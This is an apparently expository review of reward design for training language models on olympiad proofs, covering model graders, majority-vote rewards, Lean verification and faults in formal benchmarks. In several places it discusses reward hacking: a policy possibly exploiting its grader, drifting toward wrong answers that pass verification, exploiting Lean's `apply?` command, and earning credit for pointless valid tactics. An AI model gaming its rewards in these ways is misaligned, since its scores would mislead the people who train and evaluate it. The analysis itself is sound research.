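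However, some of the gain from graded training may come from the model finishing more of its proofs. After imitation, the model often wrote hundreds of thousands of tokens, repeating itself until it ran out of tokens. Early in reinforcement learning, around 60% of rollouts hit the length limit. Graded training shortened them, and finishing more proofs raises the score even if the mathematics is no better. A run that rewarded only finishing within the limit would have measured this effect, but the paper doesn't include one.

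The measured gain from graded training also depends on the starting checkpoint. Reinforcement learning started from a checkpoint at step 372 of imitation training. In a separate comparison of imitation settings, the same kind of model averaged 2.85 out of 7 on ProofBench after 620 steps, or about 41%, with a standard error of 5 points. Against that score, graded training would have added about 4 points on ProofBench rather than 11.6.

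Imitation also depends indirectly on grading, because DeepSeekMath-V2 had learned from graded proofs. The cleanest test would be graded training without any imitation. Qu and colleagues tried this in an early run and report noticeable gains on both proof tests, but they leave the run out of their main results. Imitation alone also isn't enough. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, which had no previous training in long reasoning, it never averaged more than 0.29 out of 7.

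The increase to 57% and 63% comes from extra computation at test time. QED-Nano writes several proofs, then writes new ones after seeing a random selection of the earlier ones, and repeats this for several rounds. A model then judges the proofs in a knockout tournament to pick the final one. This takes about 2 million tokens per problem, 22 times as many as a single attempt. The paper gives no score for the untrained model with the same refinement, so it is unclear how much of the final result depends on training.

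### Fourteen proofs read by a person

An experienced evaluator from the team read QED-Nano's single-attempt proofs of 14 problems and judged the grade or the marking scheme too generous for six. On problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, the scheme gave a point for restating the problem in terms of permutations, a step the evaluator considered trivial. In GRPO, such a point can matter a lot if only one rollout in a group earns it.

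The largest disagreement was over problem 2 of the same olympiad, where Gemini gave the refined proof 7 points and the evaluator gave it 0. The proof used the letter D for both a point and a number, contained a wrong formula, and skipped long calculations. Yang and colleagues left this same problem to a model grader, and QED-Nano's evaluator likewise trusted Gemini's verdict on another long geometry proof.

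Qu and colleagues found no clear evidence that the policy was exploiting Gemini. This is only mildly reassuring, because the policy trained on grades from gpt-oss-20b and would have learned to exploit that model's weaknesses first. The higher scores from Gemini are better evidence that the policy learned more than how to get high grades from gpt-oss-20b. Comparing the two graders' scores throughout training would have tested this directly.

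### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the grader's own mistakes

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained their own grader for proofs. It receives no reference solution and no marking scheme for the particular problem, because they want it to work on open problems, which have neither. Mathematical experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The grader then learned by reinforcement learning to describe a proof's faults and score it. Provided that it used the right format, its reward was

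1 − |grader's score − experts' score|

Under this reward, if the experts gave a proof 0, the grader gets the full reward for a 0 even when the fault it describes does not exist. The team therefore had experts rate the grader's criticisms and trained a second model to predict those ratings. They multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's rating, and the average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96 while the grader's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the team used the second model's ratings both to train the grader and to measure the improvement, so some of the rise may come from criticisms that the model overrates.

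The policy had to write a proof and then assess it. Its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the assessment's score. The assessment's score depended on how close the policy's score for its proof was to the grader's and on the second model's rating. A worthless proof with an accurate, well-justified assessment earned 0.24, and the same proof presented as correct earned 0. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earned 1.

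As the policy improves, the remaining errors become harder to find, and the grader may miss them in a single reading. If it detects a flaw in only 10% of independent readings, 64 readings will catch that flaw 99.9% of the time, though repetition can't catch a flaw the grader never detects. However, if the grader reports a nonexistent flaw in 3% of its readings of a correct proof, 64 readings will produce at least one false alarm 86% of the time. The second model makes repeated reading practical. When the team labelled new proofs automatically, it counted a criticism only if the second model confirmed it in most of several checks.

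These automatic labels replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the labels matched expert judgement well, but they give no figure. People still had to score the first proofs and criticisms, label proofs in the earlier rounds, and check the automatic labels. Experts also graded the final contest proofs, including those for the 2024 Putnam competition, on which the model scored 118 out of 120. QED-Nano's training reward used no human grades directly, but QED-Nano benefited from DeepSeek's human grades through imitation.

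Strict proof grading can lower scores when only the final answer counts. When Qu and colleagues tried DeepSeek's method of repeated grading and revision on QED-Nano, its score on IMO-AnswerBench fell from 66.3% to 58.3%. The method rejects solutions with gaps, including some with the right answer.

### Agreement with human graders

Model graders are very good at comparing short answers. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* tested a grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro on 800 solutions, and the grader agreed with human experts on 98.9% of them. It rejected 8 of 525 correct solutions and accepted 1 of 275 wrong ones.

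The same team's proof grader does almost as well when its grades are averaged. Its average grades for 14 models had a correlation with human grades of 0.96 on 30 easier problems and 0.93 on 30 harder ones. Across 170 of Google's internal systems, the correlation was 0.87. Averaging over 30 problems partly cancels mistakes on individual proofs, but GRPO uses every grade separately. In a test on 1,000 individual solutions, the best model chose the right one of four categories 54.0% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. The models in that test didn't receive the reference solution and guidelines that the proof grader does.

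Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested graders on subtle errors. They inserted mistakes that should lose a certain number of points into correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed solutions. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference.

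Two experts reached a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. No model reached a kappa of 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53.

Gemini 3 Pro, which graded QED-Nano's proofs, reached only 0.42 to 0.46 when it read each proof once, depending on the prompt, and its grades were on average 1.35 to 1.78 points too high. This test is small and unusually hard because the errors are in otherwise expert proofs. A 4-billion-parameter model often makes more obvious errors, but QED-Nano's percentages are still probably somewhat too high. Comparisons between models are more reliable because Gemini graded them all, unless training has made one model's flawed proofs more convincing.

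GRPO cancels out an extra point that the grader gives to every proof, but not extra points that it gives only to subtly flawed ones. If a correct proof deserves 7 and a flawed one 4, but the grader gives them 7 and 6, training favors the correct proof much less strongly.

Ospanov and colleagues improved agreement by having a model argue for each possible grade and then judge those arguments over 16 rounds. This raised Gemini's kappa to 0.63. Each QED-Nano training step includes 1,024 proofs, so grading them this way would require more than 16,000 judgements.

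### When a valid proof takes another route

A reference solution saves the grader from having to solve the problem, but the benefit varies. In Ospanov and colleagues' tests, adding a reference solution and a marking scheme raised kappa by an average of 0.06. But GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B agreed better with the experts without them, apparently because these models often failed to follow the reference solution and made things up. Qu and colleagues tested the effect of adding a reference solution to a marking scheme. The error of gpt-oss-20b rose from 1.19 to 1.26 points and that of gpt-oss-120b from 1.16 to 1.24, so they left the solution out. The scheme probably already contained most of what these graders could use.

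A marking scheme can also tie the grader to one method. One of Gemini's schemes is for the problem of counting pairs of grid paths that never meet, where each path moves only right or up between fixed endpoints. The scheme is written for a solution that counts all 4,900 pairs, uses a swapping argument to show that 3,150 of them meet, and subtracts to get 1,750. Six of the seven points are for steps in this method, and one is for the answer.

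A solver could instead move both paths forward one step at a time and keep a table of how many ways they can reach each pair of positions without meeting. This also gives 1,750, without subtraction or swapping. The argument can be rigorous, but a grader that looks only for the listed steps would give it 1 out of 7.

Good instructions can reduce this problem. Under the standard ProofBench prompt, the grader should give credit for equivalent steps and not penalize a proof for omitting steps that its method doesn't need. Under QED-Nano's stricter version, the grader should also credit equivalent steps but must automatically deduct points for omitted ones, and these two instructions are hard to reconcile. The strict prompt still matched human grades best, with an error of 1.21 compared with 1.43 for the standard one. One likely reason is that valid proofs by unexpected methods are rare. *Towards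 Robust Mathematical Reasoning* notes that olympiad solutions seldom fall outside the marking scheme.

Rare unfair grades matter more in training, because each one makes the model less likely to use the unusual method again. QED-Nano still used some methods unlike the official solutions. It proved one inequality with Lagrange multipliers, a calculus technique very different from the official approach, and the human evaluator gave the proof 6 points.

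Google's proof grader made this kind of mistake on a geometry problem. The solution used a new approach and left out a condition in its main lemma, but the gap was easy to repair, so a human expert gave it 6 points. The grader gave it 0, and its output described the argument as fundamentally flawed. Yet it accepted a much worse error in a solution that followed a familiar approach. That solution relied, in effect, on the inference that if A ≥ B and A ≥ C, then B ≥ C, which is false when A is 10, B is 3 and C is 7.

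## Majority votes and the Lean proof checker in place of an answer key

Reference answers and marking schemes take work to prepare, and unsolved problems have neither. The simplest way to do without them is to take a majority vote among the policy's own solutions. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the policy write 64 solutions to each problem and used the most common final answer as the key. They then trained the policy with GRPO on 32 of these solutions, giving each a reward of 1 if it matched the key and 0 if it didn't. The method is called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) because the policy trains on the test problems, without seeing the true answers.

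### Wrong keys and mostly right rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, majority votes among Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers gave the right key for only 37% of problems, yet 92% of the rewards were right. Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 10, and eight rollouts give 7, 7, 3, 4, 12, 15, 20 and 10. The vote makes 7 the key, so the two 7s wrongly earn 1 and the 10 wrongly earns 0. The other five answers are wrong and earn 0, so five of the eight rewards are still right.

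The model's actual answers were even more scattered, and the most common one made up only 16.6% of them. Every reward is correct when the key is correct, so all the errors came from the 63% of problems with wrong keys, where about 13% of the rewards were wrong.

The 92% is less reassuring than it looks because GRPO gives rare rewards more weight. In the example, each 7 gets an advantage of +1.73, while the correct 10 gets −0.58, the same as the other rejected answers. When a vote produces a wrong key, that key always repeats one of the policy's own mistakes, as did the keys that lowered accuracy in Zhu and Kang's experiment.

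Training still helped on small test sets. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, although this model also improves under random rewards. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500.

Part of the gain probably came from the model finishing more of its solutions within the 3,072-token limit. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems, compared with 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, and its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens. After training on the easiest problems, it solved 71.2% of them, and its solutions averaged 624 tokens. Training on the hardest problems raised its score on them by only 16.8 points.

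### Why long runs decline

A vote makes the most common answer more common, whether or not it is right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that if the majority answer has probability *p*, one round of training can raise it to at most

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the weight of the drift penalty. This means that the answer's odds can grow by up to a fixed factor each round. If they grow by 10% each time, an answer that starts at 40% reaches 99% after 50 rounds. He and colleagues prove that the policy ends up giving only the first majority answer, provided that this answer keeps winning the vote and its probability keeps rising.

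Gupta and Joshi trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO's set of about 17,000 problems, using majority votes to assign rewards. At first, the policy did about as well as one trained with the true answers, but then its accuracy fell while the training reward kept rising. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. Better settings delayed the decline, but even the most stable runs collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In some runs with other settings and models, fewer than 1% of rewards were correct by the end, which can happen only if nearly all the rollouts agree on wrong answers.

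Runs with 32 or 128 training problems stayed stable over 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed. But stability doesn't mean that the votes were right. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained on 32 problems for which nearly every vote was wrong, and the policy still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. As with random rewards, the training must have brought out an ability the policy already had.

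Average scores can also hide losses. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models whose average accuracy stayed level or rose, even though together they became unable to solve 21.6% of problems and newly able to solve only 0.7%.

### A vote that needs a proof

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, keep the vote but check the winning answer with Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, that checks formal proofs step by step. It can't read a problem in English, so three models with 32 billion parameters each do the rest of the work:

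- The first translates the problem and the winning answer into a Lean statement, making up to eight attempts.
- The second compares the statements with the original problem and selects one that matches.
- The third writes up to 16 proofs of this statement and stops as soon as Lean accepts one.

One problem asks for the maximum of xy(72 − 3x − 4y), where *x* and *y* are positive and 3x + 4y is less than 72. For the answer 1152, the Lean statement to be proved is that 1152 is the least upper bound of the expression. The proof shows that x = 8 and y = 6 give 1152 and that no other choice gives more. The three numbers 3x, 4y and 72 − 3x − 4y add up to 72, so their product is at most 24³. That product is 12 times the original expression, and 24³ is 12 times 1152, so the expression is at most 1152. Once Lean accepts the proof, every rollout that ended in 1152 gets a reward of 1 and the others get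 0. A 72-billion-parameter model grader misjudged the same answer after setting *x* equal to *y* without justification.

### Rewards without a proof

If the third model finds no proof, the answer may be wrong, or it may be right but hard to prove. Giving every rollout 0 would be safe, but the policy would learn nothing from the problem. Chen and colleagues instead use these rewards:

majority answer: −cα + cα²

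any other answer: α(z − z̄) + cα²

Here α is the majority's share of the rollouts and *c* sets the size of the penalty. For a rollout outside the majority, *z* is the share of the other non-majority rollouts that agree with it, and z̄ is the average of *z*. The rewards for each group add up to zero.

Suppose four of eight rollouts end in the answer 12, three in 6 and one in 9. The results below use c = 0.01, as in the experiments.

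| Answer | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| 6 | 3 | +0.086 | +0.84 |
| 9 | 1 | −0.248 | −2.42 |

The unproved majority answer receives almost no penalty here, although Chen and colleagues describe this as penalizing it. The update mainly makes the runner-up more likely and the rarest answer less likely, although Lean has checked neither. This helps if 6 is correct. But in their experiments, about 78% to 85% of the groups with a wrong majority contained no correct rollout, so the runner-up was usually wrong too.

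The rule can also penalize correct answers. If seven rollouts agree on the right answer but there is no proof for Lean to accept, each of them gets −0.38 and the one that disagrees gets +2.65.

### Nearly level with true answer keys

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems and tested them on nine benchmarks. Five covered mathematics, and the other four covered programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

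| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Lean; rewards the majority if there is no proof | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Lean; gives 0 if there is no proof | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| JURY-RL | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| True answer key | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |

Averaged over all the tests, JURY-RL comes within 0.2 points of training with true answer keys for the smallest model and matches it for the largest. On the five math tests alone, though, Qwen2.5-7B averages 48.4 with true keys and 46.9 with JURY-RL. JURY-RL makes up the difference on the other tests, mainly on MMLU-Pro, which covers many subjects.

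The third row shows how uncertain these comparisons are. Rewarding the majority answer whether or not it is proved is the same as a plain majority vote, so the second and third rows should match, but they differ by 4.4 and 7.3 points for the two Qwen models. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against rewarding unproved majorities, but by their own formula, the gap must come from chance or from some other difference between the runs. JURY-RL leads majority voting by only 0.9 to 2.8 points, although it does so in all three models, and it leads giving 0 without a proof by 0.7 to 1.9 points.

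### One accepted answer in six is wrong

On the training problems, the Lean pipeline had a precision of 84.5% and a recall of 88.0%. The model grader had higher recall (96.1%) but lower precision (75.9%).

Chen and colleagues attribute the pipeline's false positives to translation, not to Lean's checking of proofs. Suppose the policy votes for 2000 in the maximum problem, and the first model writes only that no value exceeds 2000. That statement is true and provable, so the wrong answer earns the reward. The second model should catch such mistakes, but in a test on MATH-500, 12.3% of the statements it approved did not match their problems.

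The false-positive rate may also have risen during training. Qwen2.5-7B's majority vote was right for 50.9% of problems at the start and 67.9% after 400 steps. If precision and recall stayed the same, the pipeline accepted about 17% of wrong votes at the start and 34% at the end. The policy may have drifted towards wrong answers that pass, or the problems it still got wrong may have been the ones the first model translates badly.

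Missing proofs did less harm. With one proof attempt instead of 16, recall was only about 30%, yet accuracy after training was about the same. The method is slow at first, since verification adds about 200 seconds to a training step that otherwise takes 100. The program saves its verdicts, so the extra time shrinks as the same answers come up again. Harder problems are also more difficult to translate. The first model produced valid Lean code for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems.

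### What Lean does not check

The Lean kernel checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement matches the original problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) looked for such mismatches and other faults in five collections of Lean problems. Automatic checks of 13 versions of these collections produced 4,833 findings. These are not all separate errors, because many are only warnings and the versions overlap. A computer could confirm the fault in 398 of the findings.

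| Fault | Example | Possible effect on the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected arithmetic | With natural numbers, Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0; it also computes 2/0 as 0 | The statement may become easier, harder or impossible to prove |
| Missing question | The problem asks for an inequality and the cases where the two sides are equal, but the statement contains only the inequality | Half a solution earns the full reward |
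| Contradictory assumptions | A statement assumes that no number below *N* is a period of a sequence, but its definition always counts 0 as a period | Any conclusion has a proof |
| Error in the original problem | The source swaps two variables in the formula for an equation's solutions | A correct solution may earn nothing |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues measured the effect of impossible statements by correcting 20 of them. Two provers with 7 and 8 billion parameters had solved none of the originals but solved 3 and 2 of the corrected versions. In training, an impossible statement gives no signal, while one that is too weak lets the model earn a reward for proving something easier than the problem.

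Automatic checks miss most mismatches between a formal statement and its source. In *ProofPatch* (2026), a set of automatic tests was right about 45 of the 47 statements it flagged as faulty, but it caught only 5% to 8% of the mismatches. Most of those it missed were true and consistent statements about something else. Human review also misses errors. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) contains theorems from 50 papers, translated by hand and then reviewed. AI models later found mistakes in the translations for 11 of the papers.

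### Rewards for formal proofs

A policy can also write its proofs directly in Lean. Its answers then need no translation, although someone still has to write the formal statements correctly. QED-Nano writes its proofs in ordinary language, and they need a model to grade them.

*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a policy that earns +1 if Lean accepts its finished proof and −1 otherwise. The policy can prove one intermediate result at a time, search Lean's library of known theorems and run Python programs. Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, and its tool calls per attempt fell from 15 to about 10. It then solved 359 of 660 problems (54%) from the Putnam competition. With two more models to plan the proofs and break them into parts, the system solved 88%.

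One of these extra models writes an outline of intermediate results, leaving their proofs for later. Lean can check that the results together imply the theorem, but a false result could imply anything. Language models therefore also check whether each result is true and whether the outline makes the problem easier. The outline earns +1 only if it has at least three intermediate results and passes both Lean's check and the models' checks.

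A policy may also exploit the software around the kernel. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, the `apply?` command could report success without a complete proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this problem in at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2, including two by its 7-billion-parameter version.

### A grade for every step of a formal proof

A Lean proof consists of commands called tactics, and Lean reports which of them fail. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) grades each tactic from these reports, without a process reward model. If the whole proof passes, every tactic scores 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get one score, and the failing tactic and all later ones get another.

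The method starts with GRPO's usual advantage for the whole proof. It then subtracts the group's average proof reward from each tactic's score and adds the result to the advantage of the tactic's first token. Suppose Lean accepts two of eight proofs, and each tactic in a failed proof scores 0.5 if it comes before the error and 0 otherwise. A failed proof has an advantage of −0.58. The first token of a tactic before the error gets −0.58 + 0.25 = −0.33, and the first token of the failing tactic gets −0.58 − 0.25 = −0.83. If all eight proofs fail, the first tokens of tactics before the error get +0.5 and those of the other tactics get 0, so the policy can learn from a problem that would provide no signal under ordinary GRPO.

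Kim and Yun tested this on two 7-billion-parameter provers. For STP-Lean, the stronger one, they counted a problem as solved if at least one of 32 or 64 attempts succeeded.

| Test | Attempts | Before this training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniF2F | 32 | 55.9% | 57.1% |
| MiniF2F | 64 | 56.7% | 59.2% |
| ProofNet | 32 | 17.2% | 18.6% |
| ProofNet | 64 | 19.1% | 19.0% |

The largest gain, 2.5 points, is about six of MiniF2F's 244 test problems. These figures reflect the whole training, not the step grades alone, but Kim and Yun report that adding step grades beat rewarding only complete proofs in most settings. The grades measure only whether a tactic is valid, and a valid tactic may not bring the proof any closer to its goal. With the scores in the example, a policy that never completes a proof could still receive credit for adding valid but pointless tactics before its first error.
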